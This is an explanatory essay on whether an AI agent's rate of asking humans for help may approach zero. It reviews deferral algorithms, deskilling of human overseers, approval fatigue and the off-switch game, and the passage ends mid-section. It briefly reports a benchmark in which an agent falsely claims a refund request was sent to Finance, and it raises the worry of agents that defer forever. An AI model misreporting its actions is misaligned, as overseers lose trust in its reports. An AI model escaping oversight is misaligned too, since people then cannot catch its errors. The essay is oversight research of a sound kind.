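# Should an AI's Rate of Asking for Help Ever Be Allowed to Approach Zero?

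## What asking for help does, and what a vanishing rate means

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as looking up records, sending messages or moving money. Many agents can hand a decision to a person instead of acting alone. A designer can let agents ask for help less often as they learn, or can make them keep asking at some minimum rate permanently. Much of the mathematical work treats a falling rate as a mark of success, but research on how people lose skills when they rely on machines gives reasons to worry about it.

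*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, includes the rules for an agent that handles refunds at an online shop. The agent must check who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible, and only then pay exactly the authorised amount. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate. Suppose that the agent may also pass any ticket to a clerk, for any reason. Passing a ticket on is *asking* (the literature also uses "querying" and "deferring"), and the share of tickets on which the agent asks is its *query rate*.

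The clerk appears in the literature in two forms. In the mathematics, the clerk is a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy that answers each question by showing what it would do. The learner's *regret* is how much worse it does than the mentor would have done. In the shop, the clerk is a *supervisor*, who has limited working hours, answers questions and also checks the agent's work.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". How often the agent should ask for help after that is an open question. In a *decaying design*, the agent's query rate approaches zero as it gains experience. A *deferral floor* keeps the rate at or above some minimum, however confident the agent becomes.

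### Four things a question provides

The most obvious benefit of asking for help is getting the right action on the current ticket. Researchers value questions this way in "learning to defer", the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses between its own answer and an expert's. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the standard set-up, in which asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. Suppose a wrong decision on a €200 refund costs the shop €200, the agent errs on 10% of such tickets, the clerk errs on 2%, and the clerk's time costs €3. Asking then saves €16 on average, well above the fee. Once the agent errs on only 3%, its expected loss is €6 against the clerk's €4. Asking then saves €2, less than the €3 fee, so under the same rule the agent should stop asking, whether or not anyone planned for that.

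The clerk's answer is also an example for the agent's next round of training. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 customer-support staff at Airbnb annotated a language model's suggestions across more than 5,000 live cases. They marked which of two replies was better, why they used or rejected it, and what knowledge the system lacked. Retraining on these notes raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 for notes gathered offline, and updates took weeks instead of three months. Notes on missing knowledge were more reliable when staff wrote them during the case than afterwards (76.5% agreement against 63.9%). The staff did not wait for the system to ask, so the pilot measures how useful answers are but doesn't test how well a system can choose its questions.

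The shop's owner or an auditor can also learn from questions, because only tickets that a person has checked can show how often the agent errs. An *agent-triggered question* is one the agent asks because its own uncertainty estimate is high, so the clerk sees the doubtful tickets and nobody learns about the confident ones. A *random check* sends the clerk a randomly chosen ticket, whatever the agent's confidence. If a reliable clerk finds no error in 100 randomly chosen tickets, the owner can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 3%. A hundred agent-triggered questions don't support a similar conclusion about the remaining tickets. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for routinely gathering similar statistical evidence.

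Agents can easily make confident errors. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose written rules differ slightly from what the firm wants. In one example, an airline meant to compensate anyone with a delay, but its written policy covers only customers who report a delay and want to change their booking. An agent that follows this policy turns away a customer who only complains about a delay, and has no reason in the text to doubt its decision. Agents with existing memory methods, which treat the written policy as correct, almost never got such cases right.

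The remaining benefit goes to the clerk, who keeps the skill of deciding refunds by practising it. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's unaided skill because a machine now does the task. The model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) assumes that skill grows with independent work and drifts towards a default level under delegation. There is evidence for this among airline pilots. According to research cited in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), their manual flying skill is far more closely related to how much they have flown by hand recently than to their total experience.

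Practice protects *oversight capacity*: people's ability to notice that a system errs, to know the better action, and to get it carried out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Practice mainly improves the overseer's knowledge. It doesn't give causal power to a clerk who spots a bad refund but cannot stop the payment.

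Most learning theory counts only two benefits of asking for help, the correct action and the training data. It leaves out keeping the mentor in practice and checking how bad the agent's work is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an algorithm by its regret and its number of questions, and they want the agent to become "self-sufficient". Under their assumptions, the other two benefits don't matter. The mentor has a fixed policy and so cannot get rusty, and the theorem bounds the regret, so nobody needs to sample the agent's work. In a shop, the clerk who answers the questions can get rusty, and there is usually no theorem to bound the agent's mistakes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do let the expert's reliability change, but their main examples are changes within a work session or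 a working week, such as fatigue, rather than skill lost through disuse.

### What "the rate goes to zero" can mean

The query rate at decision t, written q_t, is the probability that the agent asks about the t-th ticket. For simplicity, we assume it depends only on t. The running total Q_T = q_1 + q_2 + … + q_T is the expected number of questions in the first T tickets, and Q_T/T is the expected share of those tickets on which the agent asks.

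A claim that the rate vanishes may mean that q_t, the probability of asking about ticket t, goes to zero, or that the share of tickets asked about does. Theorists usually mean the share, and call the total number of requests "sublinear in T", where T is the number of tickets. If q_t goes to zero, so does the share, but the share can go to zero even if q_t doesn't. For example, an agent that asks about tickets 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on asks 1,000 times in a million tickets, and the share keeps shrinking, but the agent is still certain to ask at the next square number.

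The totals behind a vanishing rate differ enormously:

| Design | First thousand tickets | First million | First billion | Without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_t = 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| q_t = 1/t | 7.5 | 14 | 21 | no limit |
| Q_T = T^0.9 | 500 | 250,000 | 126 million | no limit |
| Constant 2% floor | 20 | 20,000 | 20 million | no limit |

With q_t = 1/t, the agent never permanently stops asking. If each draw is independent, it always has an even chance of asking again before the number of tickets doubles, though after a million tickets that doubling takes another million. With q_t = 1/t², the agent asks about the first ticket and then has a one-in-two chance of never asking again. The expected number of questions it ever asks is π²/6, or about 1.64. Both rates approach zero, but only the second has a finite total, so only the second agent eventually asks its last question.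 If the shop changes its policy after that, the agent can't discover the change by asking.

Published algorithms cover much of this range. A "Knows What It Knows" learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of them true. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), it makes no mistakes, and the number of questions it asks is at most one less than the number of candidates, so with 50 possible refund policies it asks at most 49 questions. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) contrasts this view of abstaining as short-term with abstaining over the long run. In *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015), the total number of questions grows logarithmically, like that of the 1/t agent, when some candidate rule fits the answers perfectly and a further condition on the problem holds.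 Noise in the answers raises the total. In *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019), Huang, Salgia and Zhao derived totals from about the square of log T to nearly T, depending on how noisy the answers are.

The T^0.9 row comes from Plaut and colleagues. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe an input. A ticket described by its price and the days since purchase has n = 2, which gives an exponent of 0.9. With ten dimensions, the figure for a million tickets rises from 250,000 to about 720,000. The algorithm also needs to know T in advance, and it asks many of its questions at random, with a probability that stays fixed throughout the run. For a million two-dimensional tickets, that probability is about one in four. The rate approaches zero only in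 the sense that longer planned runs have lower rates, and the probability would not fall to 1% until T reached 10^20.

So an agent whose rate of asking decays can still ask often. The T^0.9 agent asks more questions in total than the agent with a constant 2% rate until both have handled roughly 10^17 tickets. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that its imitator's query probability converges to zero, and notes that the bound still "allows infinite querying".

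### Three forms of floor

A deferral floor is a number f greater than zero such that q_t never drops below f. The total then grows at least as fast as fT. Random checks are the simplest way to set a floor. For example, the shop could send one in fifty tickets, chosen at random, to the clerk. These checks are the best source of evidence about errors, because the agent doesn't choose which tickets are sent.

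A shop can also name classes of decision on which the agent must always ask. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit but needs approval from Finance for a larger refund. Such a rule requires the agent to ask about every larger refund, but the overall rate of asking can still fall to zero if large claims stop arriving. The rule also depends on the request reaching somebody. In the benchmark, no approval exists, and one of the wrong replies is to claim that the request has gone to Finance. To check whether the rule is working, a shop should therefore count the tickets that reach Finance, not the agent's messages about them.

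Practice cases are for the clerk's benefit. The shop gives the clerk old, invented or live tickets to decide without seeing the agent's proposal. The agent may learn nothing from a ticket whose answer it already has, and under the standard accounting of loss against fee, the exercise has a cost and no benefit.

### Input shift and target shift

The world can change in two ways after an agent is deployed. One is *input shift*, in which new situations arise but the right answer to each situation stays the same. Say the shop starts to sell wardrobes, and photographs of dented doors begin to come in. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation p(y|x) between input and answer does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime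 images and then has to work at night.

*Target shift*, or drift, means that the right answer to the same situation changes, so p(y|x) changes. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 45, the agent should now pay a day-40 request that it would rightly have refused last week. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates this kind of change artificially by keeping the inputs the same and remapping their labels over time.

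The difference matters for agent-triggered questions. A dented wardrobe looks unfamiliar, so an agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs will start asking again, even if it had rarely asked the month before, but an agent on a fixed 1/t schedule will not. The day-40 request looks like thousands of tickets the agent has already handled, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. A random check can catch the error if the clerk knows the new rule.

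Telling the agent about the change helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave fifteen open-weight models two versions of 24 tasks. One version included the final information from the start, while the other began with an outdated item that was later explicitly corrected. Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 succeeded with the final information but failed with the correction, and 20 did the reverse. Each version ran only once, so chance explains some of these differences, but the corrected runs clearly did worse overall.

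### Why designers want decay, and why others want a floor

The first reason to let the rate of asking decay is that questions take up the clerk's time. An agent that asks about every ticket saves nobody any work. The clerk's attention also wears out. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates an expert whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines with workload. If the clerk tires in the same way, each needless question after the warm-up makes the next answer a little worse.

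People who are asked to approve action after action also stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests were probably harmless. In a more telling experiment, Anthropic slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support a product change that removes most of the prompts, but that motive doesn't easily explain the fall within a session.

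People who want a floor on the rate of asking start from the other two benefits, the evidence and the practice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a person should weigh an AI system's output alongside their own reasons instead of letting it replace them, partly because this keeps the person engaged and limits the loss of expertise. This argument sets no rate of asking, but it does require people to keep making judgements. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that under standard learning assumptions, an algorithm without a floor can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear, even when some errors are permanent.

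The evidence on fatigue is weaker against a low floor, because it comes from people who face dozens of requests in a sitting, and a clerk who decides three random tickets a day is in a very different position. But it does rule out treating a floor as only a number of questions to ask. A ticket that the clerk approves unread yields no correction and no practice, and it is worse than nothing as training data or as evidence of the agent's error rate, because it records agreement with something the clerk never considered.

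## Learning algorithms that ask less and less

Most learning algorithms find out what an action does by trying it, so they work only if no single mistake is fatal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the simplest case where that condition fails. An agent can press one of two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 every time. The second moves the agent into a state where it gets 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a *trap*. In a second possible world, the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot safely try either button, and an algorithm that keeps exploring at random will eventually enter every trap it comes across.

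A mentor who knows what the buttons do can solve this problem with one answer. A few papers build on that observation to design agents that provably end up doing about as well as their mentor, even though their query rate goes to zero. These proofs are the main reason to think that a decaying design can be safe, so it matters what "goes to zero" means in each proof and what the proof requires of the mentor.

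### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a reinforcement learner, meaning a program that learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent keeps a list of *world models*, possibly an infinite one. Each model is a complete rule for what the agent will observe and earn after any sequence of actions. The agent gives every model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain weight. It keeps a similar list of models of the mentor. At each step it does the following:

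1. It takes world models from the top of the ranking until together they hold more than a share β of the weight, say 95%.
2. For every possible plan, it works out the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, and it picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. That figure is the *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, in proportion to their weights, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world.
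4. If the mentor's figure beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor takes this step. The mentor also takes it whenever the pessimistic value is zero.

Suppose the refund agent considers paying small claims without looking up the order. Most of its models predict satisfied customers, but one model that still has enough weight to count predicts widespread fraud and no reward afterwards. The plan's pessimistic value is therefore zero, even if the plan looks good on average. Early on, nearly every plan looks bad under at least one such model, so asking the clerk usually looks better and the agent asks a lot. As evidence accumulates, the top models' predictions about the results of the agent's own behaviour become accurate. The pessimistic value rises towards the true value, and the apparent advantage of asking the clerk shrinks.

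Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the long run, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They don't show how quickly either happens. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), described an agent that asks "finitely many times", but the theorem also allows an agent that asks infinitely many times, such as one with q_t = 1/t.

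The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, such as the agent emptying the shop's bank account. Somewhere on the agent's list is a world model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Observations before E can't distinguish this model from the true one, so it keeps a constant fraction of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to include it, every plan that leads straight to E has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent does something else or hands the step to the mentor. So if E ever happens, the mentor probably caused it. The designers only need a limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened, and don't have to describe E or even think of it.

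This protection can require extreme pessimism. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the starting weight of the true world model and c is the weight of the disaster model relative to it. If both are one in a thousand, a failure probability of 1% requires the agent to consider models that hold all but a hundred-millionth of the total weight. Letting the mentor act for a long initial period would help, because it raises the weight of the true model before the agent starts. michaelcohen doubts how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism anyone could trust, and Shah adds that it might end up always deferring. The theorem rules that out for any β below 1, but it gives no rate, so the agent could keep deferring for longer than any shop will exist. Nobody can run the agent as defined, except with a very simple list of models.

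*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a successor design with a bound on how quickly the agent learns to match its mentors. The design replaces the worst-case calculation with a change to the agent's beliefs about rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as some large negative number −L are possible, so after a long run of good rewards, trying anything new offers little gain and risks a large loss. A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. Separately, at step t the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a stretch of steps whose length grows with the logarithm of t. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any fixed tolerance, the agent comes within that tolerance of its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T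 steps, excluding mentors it almost never samples.

This random asking fades during a single run, which is unusual. It also fades slowly, because t^(−1/3) is only the chance of starting a stretch of mentor control. Around the millionth step, an agent that plans about a hundred steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99) has a 1% chance per step of handing over to a mentor, but each stretch lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control roughly 70% of the time. Around step 10^12, they are in control about 4% of the time.

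### Asking with the leftover probability

Cohen and colleagues drop the reward, and their agent only tries to act as its mentor would. It keeps a weighted list of mentor models and considers a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. For each action, the agent uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to the mentor taking it. When the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

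Suppose the imitator has two serious models of the clerk. One predicts that the clerk pays a certain type of claim 90% of the time, and the other predicts 70%. The imitator then pays with probability 70%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%. If a third serious model predicts that the clerk always refuses, the imitator never pays without asking, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 90%. The query rate therefore measures how much the models disagree, and the imitator takes an action without asking only if every serious model gives that action some probability.

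Cohen and colleagues tried this on a toy problem. The mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or about half a million, possible mentors. A client quits once the evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities reaches 100 to 1, so a client who always wants a star quits the first time a recommendation lacks one. Over 20 random seeds, the imitator asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

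That is 1.5% of steps, but on five steps out of eight no client wants anything and there is nothing to decide. The imitator therefore asked about roughly 4% of the actual requests, which is still low for an agent that started out knowing nothing about the clients. The imitator is cautious by design. At step 1,000 of one run, the model with nearly all the weight gave a particular recommendation a probability of 22%, but the imitator used 11% because a far less likely model still counted as serious. The toy problem is also about as favorable as possible, since the true mentor is on the list and never changes.

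The general theorem is that the query probability "converges to 0 in mean cube". In other words, if we cube the query probability at every step and add up the results over an endless run, the expected total is finite. It is easiest to see what this allows by trying some schedules:

- With q_t = 1/√t, the cubes have a finite sum, so the theorem allows this schedule. The agent asks about 2,000 questions in a million steps and never stops.
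- Totals that grow almost as fast as T^(2/3) are possible too, or around 10,000 questions in a million steps before constants.
- A constant 2% is not possible. Each cube is only 0.000008, but the sum has no limit.
- Asking with certainty at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is not possible either, even though the share of steps with a question goes to zero.

So the theorem rules out any permanent minimum rate of asking, as well as an endless series of questions that the agent is certain to ask, even if they are rare.

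That finite total is at most |A|·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true mentor model. The toy run used α = 10^(−14). With 17 actions and equal starting weights, the limit comes to about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out the imitator asking at every step for as long as anyone could run it. The run's total of 487 questions is an experimental result, far below anything the theorem guarantees. A larger α would shrink the limit, but the probability of ever dropping the true mentor from the serious models can be as high as α/w, so α has to stay well below w. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting dependence on w disappointing, and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

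In return, any course of events that would be very unlikely with the mentor in charge throughout is guaranteed to stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The guarantee is loose, and tightens only as a power of the logarithm of how rare the event is. But it doesn't require a list of bad events or a limit on how bad they can be, so it suits a shop that has never listed everything its clerk wouldn't do.

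### Delegating unless every live hypothesis calls the action safe

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every situation it has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. Apart from that, the advisor can be quite poor. In a world with no traps, an advisor who picks actions at random counts as sane. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so always asking such an advisor is a bad strategy, unlike in the designs that measure regret against the mentor.

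The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and begins to follow the best policy under that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action must be safe, since a sane advisor never enters a trap, and the agent goes ahead. If any of them rules out the advisor taking it, the agent delegates to the advisor.

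In the two-button case, the agent has two hypotheses, and under each the advisor presses only the good button. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice rules out one hypothesis, and the agent never needs to ask again.

Kosoy's bounds depend on the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, that is about 32 delegations for a horizon of a million steps and 1,000 for a horizon of 10^12. The constants are not small, because both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, a factor of about 350 for 50 hypotheses. Still, these are by far the lowest totals of any design here.

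These totals also cover the agent's entire infinite lifetime. With high probability, Kosoy's agent eventually stops asking questions. This makes it the closest of these designs to the 1/t² schedule, which has a finite total, and the most exposed if the advisor's answers later change. In Kosoy's terms, the agent is also not "anytime", because the designer has to fix the interval length and the threshold in advance to suit the horizon.

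### Asking when the case is unfamiliar

A shop can rarely list every hypothesis about its customers and its clerk, and Bayesian updating over a realistic list is too slow to compute. Plaut and colleagues avoid both problems with a rule based on distance. Here the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each of a million steps leaves only a 37% chance of getting through the run. The total regret therefore has to go to zero, which is stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, where only the average regret per step has to go to zero. The agent also never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its information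 comes from the mentor's answers.

Their first theorem shows that for any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are cases where the expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. This means the agent almost certainly doesn't survive in cases where the mentor certainly does.

To see why, suppose that a single number between 0 and 1 describes each case, and divide that range into many equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too few questions has no answer for most sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Because the payoffs vary smoothly, each wrong guess in a narrow section reduces the payoff very little, but the agent makes a great many of them.

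Suppose an agent takes a million steps and asks 10,000 questions, with 100,000 sections and payoffs that change with distance at a rate of 1. At least 90% of the sections get no answer. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000, so its chance of survival is roughly one in three. With 10^12 steps, 10^8 questions and 10^10 sections, the chance drops to about one in 240,000. The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry too little risk to reduce survival this much.

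This theorem is the best formal argument in this literature for a floor on the rate of asking. It shows that an agent with an arbitrary mentor can hope to succeed only if the number of questions it asks grows in proportion to the number of decisions it makes. However, the theorem depends on a strange mentor whose policy, unlike a refund policy, splits cases into smaller and smaller groups with unrelated answers as the run gets longer.

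The positive theorem therefore limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. A standard measure of this is the *VC dimension* of a class of policies, the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of all rules of the form "refund up to day d" has VC dimension 1. The following algorithm works if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated on a few cases. It also works for any sequence of inputs if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure.

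The first part of the algorithm is a version of Hedge, a standard method for learning from a set of candidate policies. The agent weights each policy and picks one to propose an action, with probability proportional to its weight. It asks the mentor with a fixed probability p, then reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This keeps the number of mistakes low but does not limit how bad each mistake is.

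The second part addresses this. Before taking the proposed action, the agent looks at earlier cases where it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest of these is too far away, the agent asks again. Otherwise it goes ahead. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the loss from using the mentor's answer from a nearby case is at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. So even when the proposed action is wrong, the damage is small, because the mentor took the same action in a similar case.

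With one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and L = 1, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, so the agent's total chance is at most about one percentage point higher than the mentor's. Over 10^12 steps, it makes about 10,000 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10^8, for a total of at most about 1 in 10,000. The total falls because the risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

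The table gives the query rates implied by the exponent (4n+1)/(4n+2), where n is again the number of input dimensions, and by the better exponent in a later paper.

| Input dimensions | First algorithm, 10^6 steps | First algorithm, 10^12 steps | Later algorithm, 10^6 steps | Later algorithm, 10^12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% | 28% |

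With one dimension, these rates would be good enough for any business. With ten, which is not many for a customer-service ticket, the first algorithm still asks for help on about half of all cases after a trillion steps. This is because the agent must cover the space of possible cases with answered examples, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### A rate that falls between runs

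The probability p of a random question depends on the planned length of the run and stays constant throughout it, so p is lower only in longer runs. Within a run, only the questions about unfamiliar cases can gradually stop, as the space fills with answers. There are also fewer of these questions. Over a million steps in one dimension, the bound on them is about 10,000, compared with 100,000 random questions.

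So within any single run, an algorithm that its inventors describe as becoming "self-sufficient" has a deferral floor, because Hedge needs a steady supply of answers for training. These questions are also random checks, so the shop could use the answers to estimate how often the agent errs.

The later paper by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to worlds where actions affect which situations come next. The first paper compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of cases. That comparison can understate the harm of an early mistake if the mistake leads to a situation where every action is equally bad, because the agent then matches the mentor from there on. The later paper compares them when they start from the same point and each faces the consequences of its own choices, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps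 accumulating losses for the rest of the run.

The algorithm keeps the same two parts, with different settings. The new contribution is mostly a proof that avoiding catastrophe is enough to earn a good reward as well. An agent that stays safe under every payoff function allowed by local generalization must stay close to the mentor's path. If it leaves the path, it can lose at most the rewards of all T steps, so its total regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe setting. In one dimension and over a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000 out of a possible million, or 3% of the reward. The agent asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions, and the probability of asking a random question is again constant within each run.

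When nobody knows how long the agent will run, a standard remedy that Plaut and colleagues point to is the doubling trick, in which the agent plans for a short run, then starts afresh with one twice as long, and so on. The rate of random questions stays constant within each run and falls at each restart, by about 16% in one dimension. This is a decaying design in the ordinary sense, but later caution cannot undo the risk of catastrophe in the early runs. The bounds on that risk for all the runs therefore add up to a constant above zero, set mainly by the first few runs.

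Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that the method relies on a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is, which nobody has. They expect that a set of answered cases collected before deployment would considerably reduce the number of questions. That seems like the realistic way to use the method in a shop with years of old tickets.

### What the proofs take for granted

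Plaut and colleagues explicitly assume that using the right answer from a similar case does little harm. This assumption can easily fail. If the return window closes after day 30, claims on day 30 and day 31 are only a day apart, but the right answers are opposite and a mistake costs the full refund. The assumption can still hold if the description of a ticket puts those two claims far apart, for example by including whether the window has closed. Plaut and colleagues make the same point about X-rays, where a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm should count as dissimilar if the risk jumps at 3 mm. The agent needs only the distances, not the description behind them, but somebody has to make sure the distances are right. In the other designs, the starting weights or the list of hypotheses determine which generalisations the agent treats as plausible, as the distances do here.

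The agent's hypotheses must also include the truth. Plaut and colleagues require the class of policies to contain the mentor's, and the imitator needs the mentor among its models. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's agent need both the mentor and the true world among theirs. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent needs only the true world, since it never models its mentors. Cohen and colleagues concede that including an exact model of the mentor is infeasible in many real settings, because any model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

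For a shop, the assumption of a fixed mentor matters most. Plaut and colleagues choose the mentor's policy before the run begins, and the mentor always gives the same answer to the same case. Kosoy's advisor also depends only on the current state. The two papers by Cohen and Hutter, one of them written with Nanda, use a weaker sense of "fixed" that lets the mentor's policy depend on the entire history. For example, "allow 30 days until ticket 50,000 and 45 days afterwards" counts as one fixed policy, as long as it is on the list.

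All of the designs tolerate some input shift. The distance rule suits it especially well, since the new wardrobe claims are far from every answered case. The imitator asks for help when its serious models disagree about wardrobes, and the pessimistic agent asks when some plausible model makes every plan look bad enough. Kosoy's agent copes least well because it needs a finite list of states in advance, and the theory doesn't cover a wardrobe missing from that list. Much of this tolerance comes from having a mentor at all. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only decline to act when a case looks unfamiliar. The agent does well if all cases come from one fixed distribution, but sublinear regret is impossible if every case is far from familiar ones.

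Target shift divides the designs more sharply. If the clerk starts to approve day-40 claims, the guarantees of Plaut and colleagues no longer apply, and neither do Kosoy's. Kosoy's agent may already have discarded the hypothesis it now needs. The imitator can cope if a model that includes the right change is still among its serious candidates. That model's prediction will differ from the others' on the first day-40 claim after the change, so the imitator will ask. But a model that specifies the date of a change starts with a low weight, and the bound on questions grows steeply as that weight falls. Repeated changes add to this problem. Cohen and Hutter's agent also sees its reward at every step. If refusals on day 40 start to earn less, it can learn this without asking, provided one of its world models includes the change and the shop's reward signal reflects the new policy.

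If a clerk gets rusty because the agent seldom asks, that is a special case of target shift in which the agent's own query rate causes the change. Two of the designs rule this out by assuming that the mentor's answer depends only on the current case. Cohen and Hutter's histories record actions, observations and rewards but not who chose each action, so their mentor can't respond directly to the number of questions either. The imitator's histories do record who chose each action, and its mentor's policy may depend on that. But the guarantee that unlikely events stay unlikely requires that neither the world nor the mentor's policy depend on who has been choosing the actions, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. A clerk who gets rusty violates this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. The proof that the imitator comes to act as its mentor does still holds, but the mentor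 it comes to imitate is by then out of practice.

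## Why an agent that grows certain stops deferring

The designs above use a rule to determine when the agent asks, but an agent can instead be given a reason to ask. If it is trying to do what a person wants and is unsure what that is, the person's answer is useful information. This seems safer than a rule because the agent gains nothing by evading it, but the reason to ask weakens as the agent becomes more certain, whether or not it is right.

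### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very small version of this situation. A robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, which is worth some amount U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. In the shop, the action might be paying a new type of claim, and waiting means passing the ticket to the clerk.

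A robot that decides alone acts if U is positive on average, so it gets max(E[U], 0). A perfect judge allows the action only when U is above zero, so a robot that waits gets E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

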